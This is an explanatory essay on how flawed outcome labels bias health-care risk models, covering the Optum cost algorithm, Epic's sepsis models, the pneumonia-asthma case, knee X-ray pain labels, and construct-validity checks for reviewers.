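The doctors' choices of whom to enroll differed little from random selection among patients with similar scores. The Black share of enrolled patients was 0.9 percentage points higher than under random selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to the researchers' test. Enrolled patients also had no more health conditions than randomly chosen ones. Among people with the same original scores, a model trained to predict health would have selected patients with nearly twice as many conditions.

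The table is only partial evidence about the doctors' judgement, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient used and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. Doctors may also have chosen people they thought would cooperate or benefit, which a count of conditions doesn't measure. Still, the table gives a reviewer good reason to doubt that human judgement will correct for a bad target. A doctor who sees a list of high-scoring patients can decline to enrol some of them, but can't easily notice who is missing from it.

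### The company's response

The study didn't name the algorithm. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated it on national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured people. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This confirmation was important because the original study covered only one hospital.

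The company and the researchers then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the inputs and the training method unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Part of this improvement comes from how it was measured, since the new label included a measure of health and the test counted chronic conditions. The result still shows that the developers could remove most of the measured gap without redesigning the model.

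Optum was less conciliatory in public. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* quotes the company's statement in full. In it, Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost" but called their conclusions misleading. It said that cost was one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, and that the doctor's knowledge was the most important. UnitedHealth added that Impact Pro also uses more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care.

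The enrolment data weaken the appeal to doctors, at least for this hospital. The claim about cost is accurate, but it doesn't address whether the model identifies patients' health needs. Obermeyer and colleagues give the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs so that hospitals can direct help to them. UnitedHealth told the *Star Tribune* that predicting cost was what the model "was designed to do". The model passes when judged by the company's objective but fails by the one the researchers describe, much as a credit model passes if the bank defines its purpose as predicting the label.

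The researchers also announced an unpaid collaboration with the company to develop better measures of health, which they hoped would be used in a future version of the product. The 84% reduction comes from an experiment, so it doesn't measure the effect of any version hospitals later used.

### What regulators asked for

New York's financial regulator and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, the day after the study came out. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that the letter described the results as unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reports that the officials relied on a state ban on insurers'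 use of discriminatory algorithms.

This challenged the choice of target more directly than any bank regulator's guidance does. The officials objected to using past spending to prioritize patients. Excluding race from the inputs did not answer their complaint, which was about the results.

The same financial regulator issued a broader memo in July 2024. According to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, insurers must assess whether their AI systems discriminate unfairly, and must look for a less biased alternative if they find a disproportionate effect on a demographic group. The memo covers decisions about whom to insure and at what price, so it would not apply to a hospital that uses a risk score to assign nurses.

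In 2020, Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. A review limited to algorithms that use race as an input would have missed Impact Pro. A Brookings article proposes that regulators instead check whether an algorithm predicts its ideal target accurately and equitably. To do this, they would need the algorithm's scores and good data on the ideal target, but not the company's trade secrets.

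Some reviewers already ask a version of this question. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, published in 2022, has them check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' health outcomes or needs.

### Does a cost label always cause this bias?

Rode and Leida (2020) soon reported a different result in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*. They tested two competing models sold by their own firm, the actuarial consultancy Milliman. These models also predict cost, but they make little use of a patient's past procedures and none of past costs. Rode and Leida scored people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, and compared 135,247 Black patients with an equal number of White patients of similar ages.

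Rode and Leida found no meaningful gap between Black and White patients in the average number of chronic conditions among the 3% of patients with the highest scores. With one model, the averages were 21.5 for Black patients and 21.7 for White patients, and with the other, they were 22.1 for both. Rode and Leida suggest that leaving out past costs helped, because those costs may be low for people who had trouble getting care.

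The Medicare data suggest another explanation. In the whole matched sample, Black and White patients had almost the same number of recorded conditions (9.4 and 9.3), but Black patients cost about 7% more. In the hospital study, Black patients had cost less than equally healthy White patients. If the Medicare data didn't have that gap, even a model that used past costs as an input might have passed.

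The test was also less demanding than the original because Rode and Leida had no blood tests or blood pressure readings. They counted chronic conditions from insurance claims, the same kind of record that supplied the models' inputs, so a patient whose diabetes no doctor had recorded would look healthy in both the inputs and the test. They acknowledge that undiagnosed illness could be another source of bias.

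Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) provide better evidence on inputs in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. They trained two models to predict cost, using an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. The dataset imitates the statistical patterns of the hospital's records without exposing real patients. The larger model had 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex and race. The smaller model had 128, all about current health.

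The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions and enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. Extra information normally improves a prediction or leaves it about the same, but when the label is flawed, it can improve predictions of the label while making predictions of need worse.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a condition for when this happens. As before, $Y$ is the recorded label and $Y^*$ the quantity of interest. Let $X$ be the inputs already in the model and $Z$ one more input, and suppose that

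$$E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)] > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y^*, Z \mid X)] \le 0.$$

If the model's prediction is linear in $Z$, leaving $Z$ out then reduces the average squared error in predicting $Y^*$. Past spending could meet this condition. Among patients with the same recorded illnesses, those who spent more last year will probably spend more next year, but they may be no sicker. A developer can calculate how $Z$ relates to $Y$ from the data, but usually has to make assumptions about how it relates to $Y^*$.

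The experiment doesn't show how much Impact Pro would have gained from dropping past costs. The larger model used race, which Impact Pro did not, so part of the smaller model's advantage may have come from removing race. Still, choosing inputs carefully can reduce the damage from a cost label.

### Evidence from other organisations

Other work has extended the original result but is not a fully independent replication. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, published in 2025, tested whether a small sample can reveal which label is biased. It compared the same three labels as the 2019 study, using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. It reports that its method could identify the least biased label from this sample. If that holds for other data, a hospital could check a target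 before paying to build a full model.

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) report that they have replicated their original study with other partners. Drawing on work with dozens of organisations, they say that choosing the wrong target is far more common than choosing the right one but predicting it poorly for some groups. According to slides on the guide shown at SCAN Health Plan in 2023, the team found bias "almost everywhere we looked", and retraining on a better target could fix almost all of it.

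These claims are plausible, but they lack the kind of numbers that made the 2019 study convincing. Organisations that invite experts to look for bias may also differ from those that don't.

The guide is more useful on how a reviewer identifies the target. In one example, a reviewer asks a hospital team what its "risk engine" predicts, and the team leader answers that it predicts risk. The reviewer has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that the label is next year's cost. She then asks what decision the score supports, and learns that the team wants to find patients whose health is likely to get worse.

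### Was cost a reasonable choice?

The developers had good reasons to use cost. Insurers already record it for everyone, and it combines many kinds of illness in one number. Obermeyer told Scientific American that it is "a very efficient way to summarize how many health care needs someone has". The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. The hospital's contracts also rewarded it for keeping spending down. If one purpose of the programme is to save money, it seems sensible to start with the patients who will cost the most.

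A care management programme cannot prevent some kinds of high spending. A patient with haemophilia, for example, may need very expensive medicine every year, however well nurses manage their care. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is therefore a better target than total cost, even for a hospital that only wants to save money. But it still measures care received, so it can understate the needs of people who stay away from hospitals when they are ill.

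Counting chronic conditions brings the label closer to need, but the count also depends on access to care, because a doctor has to see a patient to diagnose a condition such as high blood pressure. If Black patients are more likely to have undiagnosed conditions, the gap of 4.8 to 3.8 understates the true difference, and a model trained on the count would still score them too low. Blood tests avoid some of this problem because they measure the body directly, but a patient who never visits a clinic has no test results. A simple count also gives mild arthritis the same weight as heart failure.

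The count of diagnosed conditions is imperfect, but its flaws do not make cost a good measure of need. Missing diagnoses could explain the gap only if White patients had many more undiagnosed conditions than Black patients, even though White patients made more outpatient visits (4.9 a year against 4.3). Blood tests and blood pressure readings also agreed with the count.

### Need and benefit

The programme is supposed to help people, so the ideal target is how much each patient would benefit from enrolling. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that ranking patients by need assumes that those with the greatest need would benefit most.

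Suppose the hospital measures benefit in days spent in hospital. Let $D(0)$ be the number of days a patient would spend there next year without the programme and $D(1)$ the number with it. The expected benefit for patients with recorded facts $X$ is

$$B(X) = E[D(0) - D(1) \mid X].$$

A model of need estimates something close to $E[D(0) \mid X]$, the expected number of days in hospital without the programme. It ranks patients correctly only if those who would spend more days in hospital without the programme also have more days that it can prevent. A man with advanced cancer might spend 20 days in hospital without the programme and 19 with it, while a woman with poorly controlled diabetes might spend 6 without it and 3 with it. A model of need would rank the man higher, but a model of benefit would rank the woman higher because the programme would prevent three days in hospital for her and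 only one for him.

Theoretical work by Liu, Barocas, Kleinberg and Levy, as summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, supports this concern. Using a probabilistic model of prediction and intervention, they found that predicting outcomes alone rarely leads to the most effective policy for acting on them.

Past records don't show how much the programme helped each patient, because each patient either joined or didn't. Comparing patients who joined with those who didn't wouldn't solve this, since the hospital enrolled people partly because they were likely to become more ill. The hospital could get better evidence by assigning places at random. If 500 similar patients qualify for 250 places, the difference in average later hospital days between those who get a place and those who don't estimates the average benefit.

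Learning which patients benefit most would take many more people. If 50 of the 500 have poorly controlled diabetes, only about 25 of them will get places, and a few long hospital stays could hide a real effect. Several hospitals would probably have to pool their results. Until then, a measure of need is a reasonable substitute, as long as the hospital treats the link between need and benefit as an assumption to test.

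The hospital would also have to choose which outcome to measure in a trial. If it measured benefit as money saved, patients who rarely reach a hospital would seem to benefit little, because they have few bills for the programme to reduce. With that label, the hospital would again be treating low spending as a lack of need, even if the randomisation were sound.

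## What else goes wrong with outcome labels in health care?

A hospital that predicted illness instead of cost would have a better label, but the label could still be poor. Hospital records contain the symptoms patients report, the tests and treatments doctors choose, and the grades specialists give to scans. An illness can be missed at any of these points, so a model trained on the records will learn whose illnesses tend to be missed as well as who gets ill.

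### Strokes that nobody diagnosed

In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) trained a model to predict strokes among emergency patients. A past stroke and a history of heart disease were strong predictors, as doctors would expect. Accidental injury, colon cancer screening and acute sinusitis were also strong predictors, though they have no obvious connection to the brain's blood supply.

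The likely explanation is that these patients use a lot of health care. Someone who sees a doctor about a blocked nose will probably also see one about a numb arm, and will then get a scan. Someone who avoids doctors may decide that he slept on the arm badly. If he had a mild stroke, it never enters the records. The chance of a recorded stroke for people with recorded facts $X$ is therefore a product of three things:

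$$P(\text{recorded} \mid X) = P(\text{stroke} \mid X) \times P(\text{seeks care} \mid \text{stroke}, X) \times P(\text{diagnosed} \mid \text{stroke, seeks care}, X).$$

Suppose two women each have a 4% chance of a stroke. If the first had a stroke, she would go to hospital 90% of the time, and doctors there would diagnose it 90% of the time, so her chance of a recorded stroke is 3.2%. For the second, the figures are 60% and 70%, so her chance is 1.7%. A model that predicts recorded strokes perfectly will therefore rate the first woman's risk almost twice as high as the second's.

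The odd predictors are a warning sign, but they don't prove this explanation. Sinusitis might have a link with stroke that doctors haven't found, and a reviewer can't rule that out from the same records alone. She needs evidence about the strokes that doctors missed.

In *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, Philip and Ozkaya (2024) studied strokes that doctors in Florida missed at first, which can often be inferred from what happens to the patient afterwards. They found that doctors were roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient, mostly because they tested Black patients less often.

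The more strokes doctors miss overall, the more this distorts the label. If 2% of each group have a stroke and doctors miss 10% of the strokes in one group and 20% in the other, the recorded rates are 1.8% and 1.6%. If they miss 30% and 60%, the recorded rates are 1.4% and 0.8%, and the model will seriously understate the second group's risk.

A better label would also count the strokes that came to light later. To build it, a hospital would have to link its records with those of other hospitals and wait for the evidence to appear, and the label would still miss people who never came back. *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a later paper on heart attacks by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, also relied on what happened to patients afterwards. It used these outcomes to judge whether doctors who departed from a model's predictions had useful information that the model lacked. Often they did not, and doctors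 tested many predictably low-risk patients who gained nothing from the tests.

In their slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer and Mullainathan ask how one would get the data if money were no object, and suggest looking at how drug trials do it. For strokes, a hospital could scan every emergency patient in a sample, whether or not a doctor suspected a stroke. At an assumed $1,000 a scan, scanning 5,000 patients would cost $5 million, and if 1% of them had a stroke, the hospital would have 50 cases. That is too few to train a good model, but enough to find out whether the ordinary records miss a large share of strokes.

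### When good treatment hides the danger

Death seems a much safer label, because hospitals seldom get it wrong. But a patient's death or survival also depends on the treatment.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong in a large American project in the mid-1990s. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on the standard ranking measure, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. Another system produced rules that people could read, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

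The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have denied them the treatment that made their death rate low.

For a decision about admission, the hospital wants to know whether a patient would die at home. Call that outcome $Y(\text{home})$ and the outcome in intensive care $Y(\text{ICU})$. If those are the only two options, doctors choose between them using only $X$, and a share $a(X)$ of patients go to intensive care, then a model trained on recorded deaths estimates

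$$E[Y \mid X] = a(X)\,E[Y(\text{ICU}) \mid X] + (1 - a(X))\,E[Y(\text{home}) \mid X].$$

Suppose 25% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home and 5% if treated in intensive care. If 95% of them go to intensive care, their recorded death rate is 6%. Suppose 12% of other patients would die if treated at home and 6% if treated in intensive care. If only 20% of them go to intensive care, their recorded death rate is 10.8%. A model trained on these records would predict that asthmatic patients are about half as likely to die as other patients, although they would be about twice as likely to die if both groups were treated at home.

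Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, which recorded 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. They trained a model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model adds up contributions from single facts and from a few pairs of facts, and a reader can see each contribution as a graph. It scored 0.857, slightly higher than the less readable methods they tried. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since those patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care.

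Their solution is to let experts edit the model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The edit is quick, but it will probably lower the model's score on the 4,352 held-out patients, because asthmatic patients in that group also survived.

Deleting asthma from the model doesn't show how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatic patients at home. It also may not remove the whole pattern, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are among the 46 facts and can carry some of it. The repair also depends on experts noticing the problem. Everyone involved knew that asthma is bad for the lungs, but a doctor might accept a less surprising error. The project had rejected its neural networks because the developers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem but couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. They worried, for example, about pregnant women, who might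 also have survived because they received more care.

The ideal label would record what happens to each kind of patient at home. Collecting it would mean sending some asthmatic patients home at random. A hospital could ethically do this only for patients whose doctors disagree about admission, so it would learn little about the most dangerous cases.

Another option is to count patients as high-risk if they died or were admitted to intensive care. Hospitals already record both, so this label takes almost no extra work, and it would put most of the asthmatic patients in the right group. But the model would partly predict whom doctors send to intensive care, including any patients who don't need it.

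Whether the original label was wrong depends on who uses it. In his 2022 slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the unedited model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care that patients normally get, and patients with asthma have a lower risk of death under that care.

### Predicting what doctors already suspect

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before their staff would otherwise notice it. But no single test identifies sepsis, and researchers who need labels for thousands of patients usually infer it from what the staff did. A common research definition, Sepsis-3, requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection. In practice, researchers count an infection as suspected if the staff ordered a culture (a laboratory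 test for germs) and gave the patient antibiotics.

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, using inputs that included antibiotics. The developers had trained it to predict sepsis as recorded in billing codes, which hospitals enter to get paid.

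Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria instead of billing codes, and it occurred in 7% of the stays. The model scored 0.63 on the ranking measure, while Epic's information sheet listed 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. At the alert threshold they examined, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients.

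In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. He called a definition based only on billing codes imprecise. His explanation fits the result of a different team, which also identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and measured 0.83 for the same model. The hospitals differed too, so the label may not account for the whole gap.

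*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the model detected sepsis before doctors did. The study covered 77,582 stays at the same medical centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria. A score that rises after such an order may be correct, but it gives the doctor little new information.

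Kamran and colleagues calculated the model's performance three times, using fewer of its scores each time.

| Scores counted | Ranking measure | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A reviewer who looked only at the first row would have approved the model. By the last row, it was no better than guessing.

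Part of the decline occurs because any model does worse with less information. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment, the simple model's score fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The extra loss suggests that Epic's model relied on what doctors were doing, but the comparison shows that much of the drop would have happened anyway.

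Using each stay's highest score before the cut-off may also have made both models look worse. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, which gave many of them far longer to reach a high score by chance. The 0.47 is good evidence that the model gave little early warning at this hospital, but it doesn't mean that a low score was a sign of sepsis.

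### What would a better sepsis label cost?

The hospital would ideally train the model to predict when a patient needs treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time given by Sepsis-3. A model that predicts this label four hours ahead could therefore score well and still send its alert three hours after clinicians would have started treatment.

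Doctors could produce a better label by reading the full record of each stay and marking when treatment should have begun. If two doctors each spent 20 minutes on every stay, reviewing 1,000 stays would take about 670 hours in total. At a sepsis rate of 5%, they would find only about 50 cases, so the hospital might include more stays of patients with signs of infection. The reviewers would also know things that nobody knew at the time, and they would sometimes disagree. Eight cases are too few to establish the usual delay, but a hospital could cheaply repeat the survey with its own patients.

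### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a revised model in 2022. Its developers switched to the Sepsis-3 label, used a more flexible method, and let hospitals adjust the model to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the ranking measure, and the old one scored 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the staff's first relevant order, the new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90.

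This is a substantial improvement, but false alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. Like many automated labels, the new one also misses patients whose sepsis nobody tested for or treated. If a model correctly flags one of these patients, the flag counts as a false alarm.

An alert can also change the label. Suppose the model flags a woman who has a fever but no sepsis. Her doctor responds by ordering a culture and starting antibiotics. If her kidney tests happen to worsen that day, her records show sepsis, and the false alarm counts as a correct prediction. The four health systems were using the new model to send alerts during the study, so this could have inflated its scores. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which makes a large effect unlikely.

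Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran the new version on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts health system and checked it against three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, SEP-1 (used for American hospital quality reports), and ASE (used by public health officials for surveillance).

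| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | Ranking measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| ASE | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

The definitions of sepsis differ more than the scores do. Sepsis-3 identified more than twice as many cases as SEP-1 among the same patients, so a hospital tracking whether its alerts reduce sepsis could reach quite different conclusions depending on which definition it uses.

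Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test using only scores from before treatment, and concluded that performance did not fall significantly under any definition. That conclusion holds fairly well for scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, but it is too generous for scores from before the first lactate test, where the ranking measure under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. That is still much better than the original model's 0.47 in Michigan, but some of the new version's apparent performance also comes from scores made after doctors have begun to worry.

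Wong and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 still used the original. There is little evidence that either version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues found one promising study, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the original model. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to record more cases of mild sepsis, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if just as many people died.

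### An X-ray grade that misses pain

Developers often use an expert's reading as the label for a medical image. This works well if the expert sees everything that matters. Radiologists commonly grade knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint wears down, on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, and many researchers have taken this as a sign that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress.

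In 2021, researchers tested this by changing the label. They had X-rays and pain questionnaires from 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict how much pain the patient reported in each knee, rather than the radiologists' grades. The network's only input was the X-ray, so in principle it could learn only about pain that had a visible sign in the image. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 from the other 1,295.

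Black patients were 10.6 points worse off on the pain scale on average. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologists' grade, so the grade explained only 9% of the original gap. It was 6.1 points among patients with the same network score, so the network explained 43%. Much of the unexplained pain apparently came from features of the knee that the standard grade leaves out.

The researchers checked whether the network was just recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients, and found that it also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups. A network trained without Black patients explained only 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse samples.

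The choice of label could affect who gets a knee replacement, since patients with worse grades are more likely to have surgery. The researchers simulated a rule that considers patients for surgery if they have both severe pain and severe damage. When the rule used the radiologists' grade to measure damage, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified, compared with 22% when it used the network's score.

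Pain also has problems as a label. The network explained only 16% of the variation in reported pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers couldn't identify which features of the knee it used. They also had no evidence that the additional patients would benefit from surgery. The right label for that decision would be how much an operation reduces a patient's pain. A hospital could ask patients the same questions before surgery and a year after it. But it wouldn't have those answers for people surgeons had turned down, just as lenders have no repayment records for applicants they refused.

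A pain questionnaire costs little per patient. It is harder to link the answers to X-rays for thousands of people and to include enough of those whom the old grade serves badly. In this case a publicly funded study had already done both. Hospitals that keep only X-rays and radiologists' reports would have to start asking patients about their pain.

### What American rules require

American health regulators have come closer than bank regulators to asking about targets, but only indirectly. In its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, the federal office that certifies health record software required developers to give users basic facts about the prediction tools they supply, including each tool's output, intended use and test performance. A hospital could use this list to ask whether "sepsis" means a billing code, a doctor's order or a reviewed diagnosis, which is the crucial question for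 the sepsis model.

In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these requirements, so hospitals should check whether they are still in force. To be sure how the label is defined, a hospital can require a written definition before buying the tool.

A separate 2024 federal rule on discrimination in health care required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure traits such as race, sex, age or disability. But reviewing inputs alone would have missed the problem with the algorithm that predicted cost.

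## How can a reviewer test whether a target is a good proxy?

More of the same labels can't expose a bad target, so a reviewer needs evidence from another source and must know what that evidence should look like if the label is good. Psychologists and political scientists have long dealt with this problem because they study things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and ideology. Researchers who test how well people make decisions with a model's help have mostly ignored it. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 such experiments and found that in 66 of them the researchers treated the recorded label as if it were the thing people cared about.

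A reviewer can begin with the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare. She imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what would still worry her. Any remaining worry can't be about accuracy, so it usually concerns the target. Suppose a child protection agency wants to know which children are in danger, but its model predicts which children caseworkers will place in foster care. A perfect model would also predict the caseworkers' mistakes, so it would give a low score to a child in danger whom they would leave at home.

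In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer and colleagues recommend writing down what each tool measures next to what its users want to know. Some of their examples from American health care are:

| Tool | What it measures | What its users want to know | Why the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage index | A nurse's rating of urgency and the resources a patient will probably use | Who needs immediate attention | Equally urgent cases use different amounts of care, depending on race and insurance |
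| Mobility score at discharge | Physical movement and daily activities | Who can live at home without help | Limited mobility is harder to manage on a low income |
| Missed-appointment model | Any missed appointment | Which patients choose not to come | Some patients face more barriers to getting there |

### Turning construct validity into checks

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability from validity. A measure is reliable if it gives about the same answer twice when nothing has changed. Many American school districts rate teachers by changes in their students' test scores, and one New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. No teacher improves that much in a year, so the score was unreliable. A reliable measure can still be invalid, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to. For example, every clerk may add up a hospital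 bill to the same total, but that total can still be a poor measure of how sick the patient is.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Applied to a car lender that labels borrowers bad if they fall 60 days behind within 24 months, they lead to questions like these:

| Aspect | Question about the label |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the accounts marked bad look plausible to an experienced loan officer? |
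| Content validity | Does the label cover all of creditworthiness, including payments after month 24? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with a sound separate measure, such as repayment of other lenders? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it partly measure something else, such as seasonal pay? |
| Predictive validity | Are borrowers marked bad more likely to become insolvent later? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do bad accounts become more common when local unemployment rises? |
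| Consequential validity | Who loses access to credit because of the label, and how do borrowers and staff respond to it? |

A reviewer can check content validity mostly by thinking about what the label includes and leaves out. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Police arrest some innocent people and never catch some guilty ones, so the label includes some people who didn't reoffend and misses some who did.

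Convergent validity is easier to get wrong. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also use arrests, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives a false sense of security. A second measure is useful only if it doesn't have the same flaw as the first. A survey that asks people about crimes they have committed has problems too, but they don't depend on where the police patrol.

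To check discriminant validity, the reviewer needs to know how strongly the label should be related to other variables. The gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score is much better evidence that the health-cost algorithm's label partly measured race than the figure Jacobs and Wallach cite. They point out that only 18% of the patients the algorithm identified were Black, but that share was higher than Black patients' share of the sample.

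Unlike the usual test on held-out cases, a test of predictive validity needs a later event that is not part of the label. If the lender's label is whether an account became 60 days late, predicting the same lender's write-offs is a weak test, because an account has usually been 60 days late before the lender writes it off. Predicting insolvency or missed payments to another lender would be better evidence.

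Consequential validity can change after the developers finish. When school districts used the test-score ratings to decide who kept their jobs, some schools manipulated their scores and some teachers taught to the test. A rise in test scores then became weaker evidence of good teaching. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges, so these checks are not limited to risk models.

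### A yes-or-no label with unequal errors

A short formula shows how a flawed label misleads a model. Let $p$ be the true share of people with a condition. Let $a$ be the share of people without it whom the records wrongly mark as having it, and $b$ the share of people with it whom the records miss. The recorded rate $r$ is

$$r = (1-b)p + a(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

If the error rates differ between groups but don't otherwise depend on the model's inputs $x$, the same formula applies to people in group $g$ with those inputs:

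$$r_g(x) = a_g + (1 - a_g - b_g)\,p_g(x).$$

*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) uses this equation with error rates that depend on which treatment a person received. The algebra is the same when the error rates depend on a person's group.

Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two groups have a serious illness. In both groups, doctors wrongly record it in 2% of the healthy people. They miss 10% of the cases in group A and 35% of those in group B. The recorded rates are

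$$r_A = 0.02 + 0.88 \times 0.40 = 37.2\%, \qquad r_B = 0.02 + 0.63 \times 0.40 = 27.2\%.$$

A hospital that trained a model on these records would conclude that group B is healthier. If the hospital offers help to everyone with a predicted rate above 30%, patients in group A qualify when their true risk is above about 32%, but patients in group B qualify only when theirs is above 44%. The recorded rate rises with the true rate as long as $a + b$ is below 1, so the model still ranks patients correctly within each group, and a reviewer who looked at only one group would find nothing wrong with the ranking.

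More data would reduce the random error in the recorded rate but not its bias. With 1,000 people in group B, the recorded rate would usually be within 2.8 percentage points of 27.2%. With a million, it would usually be within 0.1 points, which is still about 13 points below 40%. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, models trained on flawed labels stopped improving by 50,000 cases.

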